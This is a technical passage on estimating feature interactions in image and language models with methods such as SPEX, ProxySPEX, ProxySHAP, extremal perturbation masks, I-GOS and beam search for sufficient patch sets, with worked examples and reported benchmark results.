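F(∅) is the mean output. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Banzhaf interaction for a group T of k regions is (−2)^k × F(T). The conversion table in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives −2F(T) for groups of every size. This is correct for single regions, but the correct value for a pair is 4F(T), so the table's value has the wrong sign and is half the size it should be.

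The expansion also explains why Shapley values miss the matching model. Shapley values depend only on the coefficients of sets with an odd number of regions, a fact on which *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) bases its method. The matching model has no such coefficients. Keeping only the odd-sized terms makes sense for estimating Shapley values, but it discards the Banzhaf interaction of every pair.

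The number of nonzero coefficients needed to describe a model depends on the expansion. If a model outputs 0.8 only when k regions are all visible, and 0 otherwise, it has one nonzero Möbius coefficient but 2^k nonzero Fourier coefficients, each of size 0.8/2^k. For five regions, that means 32 Fourier coefficients of size 0.025. If the model instead outputs 0.8 when at least one of the five is visible, it has 31 nonzero Möbius coefficients and again 32 Fourier coefficients. The Fourier expansion is moderately sparse for both kinds of combination, as long as they are small. It is also less sensitive to noise, because a Fourier coefficient is a signed average of outputs, while a Möbius coefficient adds and subtracts them without averaging.

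### SPEX

SPEX chooses masks that let it identify the large coefficients without a list of candidates. For example, suppose an image is divided into four regions, A to D, and the model outputs 0.8 when A and C are both visible or both hidden, and 0 otherwise. The only nonzero coefficients are F(∅) and F({A, C}), both 0.4. An investigator who doesn't know this can find them as follows.

1. Draw two random groups of regions, say {A, B} and {B, C}. Starting with everything hidden, flip the visibility of neither group, the first, the second, or both. The four masks show nothing, {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, because flipping B twice hides it again. The outputs are 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.8.
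2. Apply the Fourier formula to these four outputs as if each group were one region. The results are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.4.
3. Repeat the four runs with A flipped in every mask. The last result becomes −0.4.
4. Repeat them with D flipped instead of A. The last result stays at 0.4.

Each result in step 2 is a bin, the sum of several coefficients. The last bin contains the coefficients of all sets with an odd number of regions from each group: {B}, {A, C}, {B, D} and {A, C, D}. Flipping a region in every mask reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set includes that region. The bin's sign changed when A was flipped but not when D was, so the set responsible must be {A, C}. Its coefficient of 0.4 corresponds to a Banzhaf interaction of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6.

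The example saved little, using 12 of the 16 possible masks, but the method scales well. With b random groups there are 2^b masks and 2^b bins, and Kang and colleagues mostly use b = 8, which gives 256 of each. SPEX flips sets of regions rather than one region at a time, choosing the sets with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used in digital communications. Any combination of up to five regions produces its own pattern of sign changes, and a standard decoding algorithm recovers the combination from the pattern. This takes 35 flips for 37 to 92 regions and 55 for 974 to 1,992.

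The other coefficients in a bin act as noise and can make some signs wrong. Basic decoding is guaranteed to work if the number of wrong signs plus the number of regions in the combination is at most five. It is therefore guaranteed to recover a pair with up to three wrong signs, but a group of five only if every sign is right. SPEX uses a more elaborate decoder that can sometimes correct more errors.

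Two large coefficients in the same bin are a bigger problem, because their patterns mix. SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent sets of random groups, so coefficients that share a bin in one repetition may be separate in another. Once SPEX decodes a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the matching bin in every repetition, which can leave another coefficient alone in its bin.

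SPEX needs 3 × 2^b × (number of flips + 1) runs in total. With b = 8, that is 3 × 256 × 36 = 27,648 runs for a 7×7 grid and 43,008 for 1,000 parts, so about 20 times as many parts need only 1.6 times as many runs. SPEX is a poor way to find pairs on a 7×7 grid, because hiding every pair takes only 1,226 runs. On a 14×14 grid, SPEX can look for combinations of up to five patches in 31,488 runs, while hiding every triple would take more than 1.2 million.

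Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on language models, with words or sentences as the parts. HotpotQA asks questions that require information from several articles, and DROP asks questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. They measured faithfulness, as R², on 10,000 new random masks per input:

| Task and number of parts | LIME | Banzhaf values | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
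| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.59 | not run | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.53 | not run | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.43 | 0.44 | not run | 0.48 |

SPEX beat the additive methods in every row, by between 4 and 29 points. But in the three rows where Kang and colleagues also fitted a regression with all pairs, that regression achieved most or all of SPEX's gain. Larger combinations mattered more for short HotpotQA inputs. With 8 to 15 sentences, R² was 0.38 for the additive methods, 0.63 with all pairs, 0.77 with triples added, 0.84 with groups of four added, and 0.87 for SPEX. For longer inputs, the main benefit of SPEX is that it can search for interactions when there are too many to include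 them all in a regression.

The one image example for SPEX is a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball, divided into a 6×8 grid of patches that were hidden by blurring. The output was the log probability that a vision-language model would describe the image as "A dog playing with a basketball." SPEX found synergy between patches of the dog and the ball, and redundancy among patches of the dog. A sentence's log probability is the sum of its words' log probabilities, so if "dog" depended only on the dog and "basketball" only on the ball, those two words would produce no interaction between the dog and the ball. The synergy therefore suggests that some of the wording depends on both objects, though a single photograph is weak evidence.

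### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are expensive for a large model. ProxySPEX reduces the number by first training a cheap stand-in:

1. Run the model on random masks that show each part with probability 0.5.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the mask.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
4. If it improves predictions on held-out masks, re-estimate those coefficients by regression on the original runs.

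A decision tree splits the masks by whether one region is visible, splits each group again by another region, and assigns a number to each final group, or leaf. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. Step 3 needs no further runs of the model, because the coefficients can be calculated from the trees themselves. At each split, the average of the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients for sets without the splitting region, and half their difference, hidden minus visible, gives the coefficients for the same sets with that region added.

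A tree for the AND model splits first on A. If A is hidden, the output is 0. If A is visible, a second split on B gives 0 when B is hidden and 0.8 when B is visible. The branch with A visible therefore has a mean of 0.4 and a coefficient for B of (0 − 0.8)/2 = −0.4. In the branch with A hidden, both values are 0. Combining the branches gives F(∅) = 0.2, F({A}) = −0.2, F({B}) = −0.2 and F({A, B}) = 0.2, as in the table above.

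Butler and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs from MS-COCO. For the photographs, the model was CLIP, and the parts were 48 image patches plus the words of the caption, 60 to 85 parts in total. They used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) runs, where n is the number of parts. A 7×7 grid would need about 550 to 2,200 runs.

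On the film reviews and the captioned photographs, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Including tree training, it was about three times as fast as SPEX on the reviews and five times as fast on the photographs. Averaged over the four datasets, it was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO with single effects only, depending on the number of runs. LASSO's faithfulness levelled off as runs increased, and SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger numbers of runs.

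The fitted terms can also help choose which parts to hide together. Suppose an image contains two interchangeable dogs with Banzhaf values of 0.4 each, and a third region that adds 0.3 independently. An investigator who may hide only one region and follows an additive ranking would hide a dog, which changes nothing because the other dog is still visible. A model with a pair term predicts that hiding one dog will have no effect, so the investigator would hide the third region instead. Hiding the parts selected by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than hiding those selected by additive methods.

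### Hierarchy and the choice of expansion

Butler and colleagues justify using trees by reporting that when a combination has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. They call this pattern hierarchy. They took 20 inputs each from the film reviews and the captioned photographs, ran SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9, and listed the largest coefficients. For each set on the list, they calculated what share of its subsets with one part fewer were also on the list, then averaged the shares. For example, if the list is ∅, {1}, {2}, {1, 3}, the shares are 1, 1, 1 and ½, which average 0.875. In the experiments, the average stayed above 0.8 for both tasks. A second measure counts a set if it can be built one part at a time with every intermediate set on the list, and it was nearly 100%. A third counts a set only if all its subsets are on the list, and it fell somewhat as the list grew longer.

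Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier expansion itself. A model that responds only when five regions are all visible has equal-sized coefficients for all 32 subsets of those regions. It therefore scores 100% on all three measures, even though showing only four of them has no effect. In the Möbius expansion, the same model has one coefficient, for the full group, and no hierarchy. A longer list can also raise the scores, because once it includes every single part, every pair on it automatically scores 100% on the first measure.

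The finding does show that parities don't dominate these models. In the matching model, the largest coefficients are for ∅ and {A, B}, and the average share is only 0.5, because neither A nor B is on the list. This matters because trees choose each split by how much it improves the prediction. Splitting on A helps in an AND model even before the tree considers B, but in the matching model splitting on either region alone doesn't help, so the tree may never find the pair. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness by testing trees on artificial functions made of ten random five-way parities, where the trees did worse.

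Hierarchy is therefore a good reason to try trees, but it doesn't show that a model that uses a combination of parts also uses those parts separately. An investigator can test this by showing the model some of the parts without the rest and seeing whether the output changes.

### ProxySHAP

Thies and colleagues also train boosted trees on random masks, but they calculate interactions directly from the leaves instead of from Fourier coefficients. Their method, ProxySHAP, treats each leaf as a rule with an output c, such as "A hidden and B visible: 0.8". For a group of k regions, a leaf whose rule involves m regions contributes

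c × (−1)^h / 2^(m−k)

to the Banzhaf interaction, where h is how many of the group's regions the rule requires to be hidden. The contribution is zero unless the rule involves the whole group. A tree for the OR model has three leaves: "A visible: 0.8", "A hidden, B visible: 0.8" and "both hidden: 0". Only the second contributes to the pair, and its contribution is 0.8 × (−1)/1 = −0.8, which is the correct interaction.

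Similar formulas cover the Shapley index and several others. For all but the shallowest trees, the calculation was between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast as going through the Fourier coefficients. A tree of depth d can have up to 4^d of these. The calculation also avoids dropping small coefficients, whereas ProxySPEX, in the tests by Thies and colleagues, kept only the largest ones that together made up 95% of the total squared size. Such a cut is especially likely to distort the result for a combination of many regions, because its effect is spread over many small coefficients.

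Trees fitted to a limited sample never match the model exactly. ProxySHAP can add a correction, which uses the fact that interaction indices are additive:

interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in the trees' errors

The last term is a weighted sum of the errors on the masks already run. If the trees fit well, the errors are small and so is the noise in this sum. But the weights grow with the size of the combination. Thies and colleagues prove that, for Shapley interactions of k ≥ 2 regions, the variance of such an estimate is at most a constant times

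(largest absolute value)² × n^(k−1) / number of masks

when every mask size is equally likely. Suppose the trees' largest error on a 7×7 grid is 0.2 and there are 4,000 masks. Ignoring the constant, the bound on the standard error is about 0.02 for a pair and 0.15 for a triple. The correction could easily make a triple's estimate worse. The proof also assumes that the masks used for the correction are independent of those used to train the trees. In practice, Thies and colleagues use the same masks for both because this gave better results.

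For Banzhaf interactions, the bound grows more slowly with n, in proportion to 4^k × √n. With masks at p = 0.5, the bound doesn't depend on n, and the factor for a pair is 16, as in the comparison of four group averages. On a 7×7 grid, the bound for Banzhaf pairs is about four times as large when all mask sizes are drawn equally often as it is at p = 0.5.

In tests on 32 tabular datasets, the correction improved estimates of pairwise Shapley interactions for up to 90 features, given enough masks. For triples, it made the estimates worse with more than 30 features, even with many masks. For pairwise Banzhaf interactions, it stopped helping at about 35 features with 35,000 masks. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, so estimates on a 7×7 grid, which has 49 regions, are usually better without it. For single-region Shapley values, however, Fumagalli and colleagues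 report that a correction of this kind reduced the mean squared error of a tree-based estimate from 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ on a vision transformer with 16 regions and 1,705 runs.

The full evaluation covered 54 datasets, and ProxySHAP generally had lower errors than earlier methods, often by orders of magnitude. However, 46 of the datasets are tabular, and only five involve image classifiers, with 14 to 25 regions. For the tabular datasets with more than 25 features, the models were boosted trees, which favours a method based on trees. The comparison also used default tree settings for ProxySPEX instead of its usual tuning.

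The most relevant test for images used CLIP on 200 captioned photographs, each with about 60 to 72 patches and words. The researchers tested each explanation by inserting and deleting patches and words in the order it gave. ProxySHAP without the correction did better than both ProxySPEX and the regression with pair terms that Baniecki and colleagues originally used for CLIP. Adding the correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the results. For a grid of 49 patches or more, uncorrected ProxySHAP is a reasonable first choice when hiding every pair would take too many runs or miss larger combinations.

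### How far sparsity holds

Kang and colleagues report that SPEX used fewer than one in 10^300 of the possible coefficients for the longest film reviews. That fraction is tiny mainly because the number of possible coefficients doubles with every added word. A more informative figure is the number of coefficients SPEX found, which fell from about 370 for reviews of 8 to 15 words to about 82 for those of more than 1,000, while R² fell from 1.00 to 0.71. Longer reviews probably have at least as many interactions, so SPEX likely failed to decode some of them.

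Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were as faithful as all the coefficients extracted from their trees. This shows that the trees are sparse, but the network may not be.

Other evidence comes from explanations that use both AND and OR terms, which need only one term to represent a large group of either kind. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) typically found 50 to 150 interactions per input, using a sample of the words in each prompt. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) tests sparsity in image networks by keeping the 100 strongest interactions among ten blocks of an early layer, with the other blocks left unmasked. Ten blocks can be masked in only 1,024 ways, so 100 interactions would be about a tenfold compression. Neither experiment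 shows how many interactions a whole image has.

Artificial benchmarks can't answer that question either, because their functions are often designed to be sparse. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), for example, includes a test on functions that contain one to three of the 32,768 possible parity terms.

Some simple models are not sparse. Suppose a model recognises a texture when at least 25 of 49 patches are visible. Every set with an odd number of patches then has a nonzero coefficient. An additive fit reaches an R² of about 0.64. Adding all 1,176 pairs doesn't improve the fit, because their coefficients are all zero, and adding all 18,424 triples raises R² by only about 0.11. SPEX would find many coefficients in every bin, none of which stands out.

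The choice of output scale and replacement, made before the first run, can also destroy sparsity. A model that is additive in logits over 49 regions has at most 50 nonzero Fourier coefficients on that scale, but usually has far more in probabilities. Grey patches can create false interactions between every pair of regions. Using logits, or a less damaging replacement, may therefore help more than extra runs.

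Large combinations cause a different failure. An output that depends on ten regions all being visible has 1,024 small Fourier coefficients, and SPEX's usual settings guarantee decoding only for groups of up to five. Trees are also hard to fit to such an output, because so few random masks show all ten regions.

A low R² on new masks suggests that the assumption has failed, but it can also fail when R² is high. Suppose one region adds 0.4 on its own, and ten others add another 0.4 only when all ten are visible. A fit that includes only the first region has an R² of 0.996 on random masks at p = 0.5, yet misses half of the output on the original image. Comparing the single drops with the full drop shows that the fit is missing something. Hiding any one of the 11 regions lowers the output by 0.4, so the single drops add up to 4.4, but hiding everything lowers the output by only 0.8.

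## Optimising a mask over the whole image

Random masks rarely show or hide every region in a combination of ten at once. An optimiser can build such a mask step by step. At each step, it uses the network's gradients to work out how the output would change if each part of the image were slightly more or less visible, then adjusts the whole mask. This requires access to the gradients, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only scores.

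### Deletion and preservation

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a mask value between 0 (fully replaced) and 1 (fully visible). If v(m) is the output under mask m, they look for a mask in one of two ways. Deletion seeks a small area whose removal lowers the output:

minimise v(m) + λ × hidden area

Preservation seeks a small area that keeps the output high when everything else is replaced:

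minimise −v(m) + λ × visible area

Another penalty discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and small random shifts of the image stop the mask from relying on exact alignment. By default, the method optimises a 28×28 mask for 300 steps, enlarges it to the size of the image, and uses blur as the replacement.

The weight λ affects which interactions the method can find. Suppose each hidden region adds a penalty of λ. In the two-region AND model, hiding either region removes the whole 0.8, so hiding one is worthwhile if λ is below 0.8. In the OR model, both regions must be hidden to remove the same 0.8, which adds a penalty of 2λ, so λ must be below 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the best deletion mask for the OR model hides nothing.

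### Fixing the area instead

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid this trade-off by fixing the mask's area. For preservation, they look for the smooth mask that gives the highest output while showing a given share of the image. They repeat the search for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, then select the smallest area at which the output reaches that of the original image. They call the resulting mask an extremal perturbation.

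To enforce a chosen mask area, the method sorts the mask values from low to high and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones. For a 20% mask on ten pixels, the list is eight zeros and two ones. A heavy penalty on the squared differences fixes the area and pushes each value towards 0 or 1.

To make the mask smooth, each mask pixel takes the largest value in its neighbourhood, with more distant values weighted less. Ordinary blurring would lower an isolated pixel whose value is 1, but this operation leaves it at 1. In practice, the method uses a softer version of the maximum so that gradients reach more pixels.

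Fong and colleagues state that no smaller mask can produce an equally high output. That is true only if the optimiser has found the best mask at every area, which isn't guaranteed. The sweep is also coarse, so if 10% fails and 20% succeeds, the smallest sufficient area could be anywhere in between.

They found that for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, larger masks gave at least as high an output as smaller ones, up to the selected area. They infer that networks mostly accumulate evidence steadily. The result reveals little about interactions, because additive, AND and OR models would all show the same pattern.

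Each area takes 1,600 steps, so the full sweep takes 9,600 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. Hiding every pair of cells on a 7×7 grid takes 1,226 forward passes. Optimisation is therefore more useful for fine masks and large combinations than for pairs on a coarse grid.

### What the two objectives find

For the four two-region models, the best masks made of whole regions are:

| Model | Highest output with one region shown | Smallest set that preserves 0.8 | Lowest output with one region hidden | Smallest set whose removal gives 0 |
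|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.4 | A and B | 0.4 | A and B |
| AND | 0 | A and B | 0 | A or B |
| OR | 0.8 | A or B | 0.8 | A and B |
| Matching | 0 | Neither | 0 | A or B |

Optimising a mask for preservation finds both regions of an AND pair but only one region of an OR pair, and optimising for deletion does the reverse. An investigator who runs only one of them can therefore miss one region of a pair.

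By the same logic, if a model needs any k of n interchangeable regions, preservation keeps k of them and deletion removes n − k + 1. If any one of three dogs is enough, preservation keeps one and deletion removes all three. For the flock that a model recognises from any three of five sheep, preservation keeps three sheep and deletion also removes three. Testing pairs in the complete and empty images found no interaction in that flock.

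Cutting pieces out of the masks shows how the regions combine:

1. Round every mask value to 0 or 1 and split the selected area into separate pieces. Suppose there are two, P and Q.
2. If the pieces come from a deletion mask, run the model with both hidden, with only P restored and with only Q restored. Together with the original image, these runs give the interaction with everything else visible.
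3. If they come from a preservation mask, run the model with both pieces shown, with each shown alone and with neither. These runs give the interaction with everything else hidden.

The deletion mask recovers the interaction of −0.8 in the OR model, and the preservation mask recovers the +0.8 in the AND model. Both masks give an interaction of zero for the additive model.

The flock shows why both masks matter, since each gives a description of the sheep that is correct in its own context. Restoring any one of the three sheep in the deletion mask brings recognition back, so they look like substitutes. The three in the preservation mask look jointly required, because removing any one of them ends recognition.

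Fong and colleagues also describe a hybrid objective, which maximises the output with the mask's area shown minus the output with that area hidden. In the additive, AND and OR models, this difference is 0 for either region alone and 0.8 for both together. The hybrid therefore finds the pair in all three models but can't distinguish between the models. In the matching model it finds nothing, because the difference is 0 for every mask.

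### Distant partners and flat gradients

Fong and Vedaldi contrast their method with occlusion at fixed positions, because a mask can include or exclude several regions jointly. To see how an optimiser finds distant partners, suppose regions A and B of the OR model can be partly visible, with visibilities a and b, and the output is

v = 0.8(a + b − ab)

The slope with respect to a is 0.8(1 − b). If B is half hidden, hiding a little more of A lowers the output at a rate of 0.4, wherever A and B are in the image. One backward pass computes the slope for every pixel, so the optimiser can fade both dogs at once without needing a window large enough to cover them.

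But when both regions are fully visible, both slopes are zero, so a deletion search that starts from the original image misses them, as occlusion does. The area penalty makes this worse. With λ = 0.2, hiding both regions gives a total of 0.4, which is better than the 0.8 for hiding neither. However, the optimiser moves towards hiding both only if both start less than 75% visible. If both start above 75%, the penalty outweighs the slope and the optimiser restores them.

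Starting with the evidence already hidden avoids the problem. In their *Supplementary Materials*, Fong and Vedaldi compare several starting masks and prefer the smallest centred disc that lowers the score by at least 99%. The optimiser then restores the parts of the image that don't need to be hidden. With two dogs near opposite edges, the disc has to cover most of the image, but both dogs start hidden, so the score has a useful slope with respect to the mask over each dog.

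Preservation has a different problem with the OR model. If the visible area equals that of one region, then a + b = 1 and the output is 0.8(1 − ab). This is 0.6 when both regions are half visible and rises to 0.8 as the mask moves towards either one. A slight difference in texture, position or starting mask determines which dog the explanation shows, and a single run does not show that the other would have worked equally well.

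The smoothness penalty can also favour one compact area over two distant ones. In its simplest form, it increases with the length of the mask's edge, and two equal discs have 41% more edge than one disc of the same total area.

### Masks that exploit the network

A search over thousands of pixel values can find a mask that lowers the network's score without removing the evidence for it. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of hiding the pole the network was meant to recognise. Such masks are called adversarial, after the small, deliberate image changes that make networks misclassify.

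Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, measured the effect of the smoothness penalty in their deletion method. Without the penalty, the masks were slightly better at disrupting the VGG19 network's prediction (the deletion score improved from 0.034 to 0.031) but worse at locating evidence that could support it (the insertion score fell from 0.525 to 0.371).

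Treating a low insertion score as a sign of an adversarial mask can be misleading when features interact. A correct deletion mask for the AND model hides only one region, and showing that region alone produces no output, so the insertion score is low even though the mask is correct. A better check is whether the model's score still drops when the mask and the replacement for the hidden pixels are changed. Fong and Vedaldi blurred their masks, cut them to hard edges and applied them to 5,000 images, replacing the hidden pixels with constant colour, noise or blur. The scores still fell quickly with all three.

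*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter defence, which prevents each internal unit from responding more strongly to the masked image than to the original, or with the opposite sign. Without this constraint, an optimiser could find a mask that made a network classify a photograph of an agama lizard as a limousine. The defence allows pixel-level masks without smoothing, but it could block real interactions. If one region suppresses a unit that responds to another, hiding the first should make that unit more active, which the constraint forbids.

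Wagner and colleagues also observe that deletion generally selects fewer pixels than preservation. The AND model predicts this, but it isn't strong evidence of synergy, because breaking an object's outline may take fewer pixels than showing enough of the object to make it recognisable.

### I-GOS and iGOS++

Qi and colleagues designed I-GOS to escape poor local optima, where no small change improves the mask, even though a very different mask would be better. In one of their examples, the original mask method selected a person instead of the yawl (a type of sailing boat) that the network had recognised.

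At each step, I-GOS averages the gradient over 20 scaled versions of the current mask, ranging from one that hides almost the whole image to the current mask itself. In the smooth OR model, the gradient for each region is zero in the original image but averages 0.4 along this path, which pushes the mask towards hiding both regions. This average is also each region's Shapley value.

The same averaging can remove a useful signal. A smooth version of the matching model outputs 0.8(1 − a − b + 2ab). The ordinary slope for each region is 0.8 when both are visible, but its average along the path is zero. I-GOS may therefore miss this pair, as random masks at p = 0.5 do.

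I-GOS also adds noise to the image, replaces masked areas with a strong blur and adjusts the size of each step. On VGG19 with a 28×28 mask, it reached a lower total loss than the original method at all three penalty settings tested, for example 0.224 instead of 0.335. This supports the claim that optimisation with ordinary gradients often stops at poor solutions.

On 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, Qi and colleagues report:

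| Method | Deletion, 224×224 | Insertion, 224×224 | Deletion, 7×7 | Insertion, 7×7 | Seconds per image, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful perturbation | 0.047 | 0.496 | 0.226 | 0.600 | 17.0 |
| RISE | 0.120 | 0.564 | – | – | 61.8 |
| I-GOS | 0.042 | 0.585 | 0.161 | 0.663 | 6.1 |

The two optimisation methods have an advantage on deletion because they optimise nearly the same quantity that deletion measures. I-GOS also did better on insertion, which it doesn't optimise. It often failed when the network's prediction was wrong or the network's confidence was below 0.01, and it still sometimes produced adversarial masks.

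*iGOS++* (2020) adds an insertion objective to address those masks. This raised the insertion score from 66% to 73% at 7×7 resolution and from 59% to 72% at 224×224, according to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review by the same research group. On chest X-rays, iGOS++ showed that a network sometimes diagnosed COVID-19 from a printed character in the corner, which was too small for a coarse map to locate.

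The method optimises one mask for deletion and another for insertion, then multiplies them. In the I-GOS convention, low values mark evidence, so the product marks everything that either mask marks. The final map should therefore contain both regions for both the AND and OR models. Like the hybrid objective, it finds the interacting regions but doesn't show whether the model needs both or either one. Comparing the deletion and insertion masks before multiplying them would preserve that distinction.

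### Planting two interchangeable patches

Photographs rarely come with a known answer about which regions are redundant. Khakzar and colleagues therefore generated their own examples from a trained network. They placed two patches on an image of random noise, kept the network fixed and optimised only the pixels inside the patches. The first patch had to minimise

(error from a chosen output) + [v(both) − v(second only)]²

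The second patch had the same objective with the roles reversed. When the optimisation succeeds, each patch alone produces about the same output as the two together. The squared term is the square of the drop in output from occluding only the first patch, so the experiment creates images on which occlusion fails by design, at least when noise replaces the occluded patch.

For each explanation method, they added up the credit inside each patch and correlated the two totals across images. They also ran a separate test with an irrelevant patch, which a good method should ignore. Four of the nine methods scored as follows:

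| Method | Correlation between interchangeable patches (higher is better) | Credit to an irrelevant patch (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| Extremal perturbation | −0.680 | 0.047 |

Extremal perturbation had the lowest correlation of all nine methods because it usually selected only one patch. Khakzar and colleagues describe the preservation objective, for which one patch is the correct result because including the second increases the mask's area without increasing the output. A deletion mask should mark both patches, but their results don't include a deletion version of the method.

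Guided backpropagation, which sends a modified gradient from the output back to the pixels, had the highest correlation but also gave substantial credit to the irrelevant patch. Khakzar and colleagues warn that a method can credit both interchangeable patches because it highlights everything in the image.

The correlation also doesn't measure whether the two patches receive equal credit. If one patch always receives twice as much credit as the other, the correlation is still perfect. If a method gives both patches exactly half of the same fixed output in every image, the correlation is undefined because the credits don't vary. Comparing the two credits within each image would be a better test of equal treatment.

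The results table doesn't include plain occlusion or RISE. Occluding either patch alone should barely change the model's output, so occlusion's correlation would mostly reflect small errors. RISE's random masks should assign importance to both patches, but this experiment doesn't show how reliably they do so.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made optimised masks more stable, partly by restricting their shape. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) replaces the pixel mask with one smooth outline around a movable centre. The optimiser changes only the centre and a few numbers that describe the outline, so it has little freedom to create adversarial patterns. The objective combines preservation and deletion, and uses the network's internal features instead of a class score.

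They compared the outlines with smooth extremal masks on 100 ImageNet and 100 COCO photographs. One measure was the share of a map's weight that fell inside the object's annotation. With ResNet-50, the outlines scored higher on COCO (0.602 against 0.514) and slightly lower on ImageNet (0.779 against 0.806). This score measures agreement with people's annotations, which may not match the evidence the network uses.

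In a separate check, nine starting positions all led to the same object. But stability around one object doesn't show what happens when two objects are interchangeable. A single outline can't cover two distant dogs without also covering a path between them, so Karimzadeh and colleagues allow several outlines. The user must choose how many, and in one of their examples, four outlines failed to cover the objects.

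Other recent methods change the objective or what replaces the hidden areas. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) adapts iGOS++ to models that answer questions about images, and finds that optimising one mask for both deletion and insertion is more stable than optimising two. But an investigator would need separate masks to tell AND from OR. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) optimises preservation alone and replaces hidden areas with blur mixed with distracting content, so that leftover colours and textures are less useful to the model. This makes the preserved area more credible, but the method can still return only one of two interchangeable regions.

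A search can also avoid gradients. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, sample masks that each show exactly k regions, keep the masks that give the highest outputs, and make their regions more likely to appear in the next round. With 64 regions and k = 10, about 2.2% of the first random masks would show any given pair, so the method can find an AND pair even when neither region alone has a useful gradient.

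The method, called TRACE, was tested on wrong answers from two vision-language models about which objects were in photographs. Applying a single mask corrected 94% of these errors for one model and 96% for the other. A correction shows that the regions in the mask matter as a group, but not whether they interact.

TRACE still returns only the best mask it has seen, even if a different set of regions would work equally well. The I-GOS research group found photographs in which a small patch was enough for a confident prediction, yet removing that patch barely changed the output. Some other part of the image must also have been sufficient, so the group used beam search, which follows several candidate masks at once.

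## Searching for several sufficient sets of patches

An optimised preservation mask shows one part of the image that is enough for the prediction, while beam search can return several. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, use it to look for minimal sufficient sets of patches. A set S qualifies if it keeps at least 90% of the original confidence and no smaller part of it does:

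v(S) ≥ 0.9 × v(N), and v(T) < 0.9 × v(N) for every smaller set T inside S

Here v is the probability the model assigns to the class it originally chose. If that probability is 0.80 for the whole image, it must be at least 0.72 for S alone.

### The search

On a 7×7 grid the search runs as follows.

1. Give each patch a weight from an existing importance map.
2. Start with the w patches of highest weight, each as a set of its own. The number w is the beam width.
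3. Extend each set by one patch in 15 different ways, using the 15 highest-weighted patches it doesn't yet contain.
4. Run the model on every extended set, with all other patches replaced, and keep the w sets with the highest outputs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sets reach 90% of the original confidence.

With a width of 15, each round takes up to 225 runs, so finding sets of seven patches takes up to 1,350 runs, slightly more than hiding every pair on the same grid. Shitole and colleagues' search took about 28 seconds per image at a width of 15 and 11 seconds at a width of 3.

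Suppose a model outputs 0.8 when patches A and B are both visible, or when C and D are, and 0 otherwise. A search of width 1 that starts from A can find {A, B} but then stops. A search of width 2 that starts from A and C can find both sets. A search could also reach {A, C, D}, which is sufficient but not minimal, because the output stays at 0.8 without A. Removing each patch of a finished set in turn reveals such unnecessary patches.

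### Reading the sets

Patches inside one set act together, and separate sets act as alternatives. In the example, hiding any single patch leaves one of the two sets intact, so all four single drops are zero. The pair interactions depend on the context:

| Pair | Interaction in the complete image | Interaction in the empty image |
|---|---|---|
| Both patches from the same set | 0 | +0.8 |
| One patch from each set | −0.8 | 0 |

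Testing pairs only in the complete image would reveal that the sets are alternatives, but not which patches need each other.

The same reasoning applies to any model whose output never falls when more of the image is visible. If a sufficient set leaves out patch i, hiding i leaves that set visible, so the output stays at 90% or more. With two disjoint sufficient sets, every patch is missing from at least one of them, so hiding any single patch lowers the output by at most 10%. With three disjoint sets, as with the three interchangeable dogs, searching through pairs of patches in the complete image also finds little.

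Occluding any single patch can have little effect even when no two sufficient sets are disjoint. If a model recognises a flock from any three of five sheep, there are ten minimal sufficient sets, and any two of them share a sheep. Hiding one sheep still doesn't lower the score, because no sheep belongs to all ten sets. Only a patch that belongs to every sufficient set can cause a large drop on its own, so it helps to check which patches all the sets share as well as count disjoint sets.

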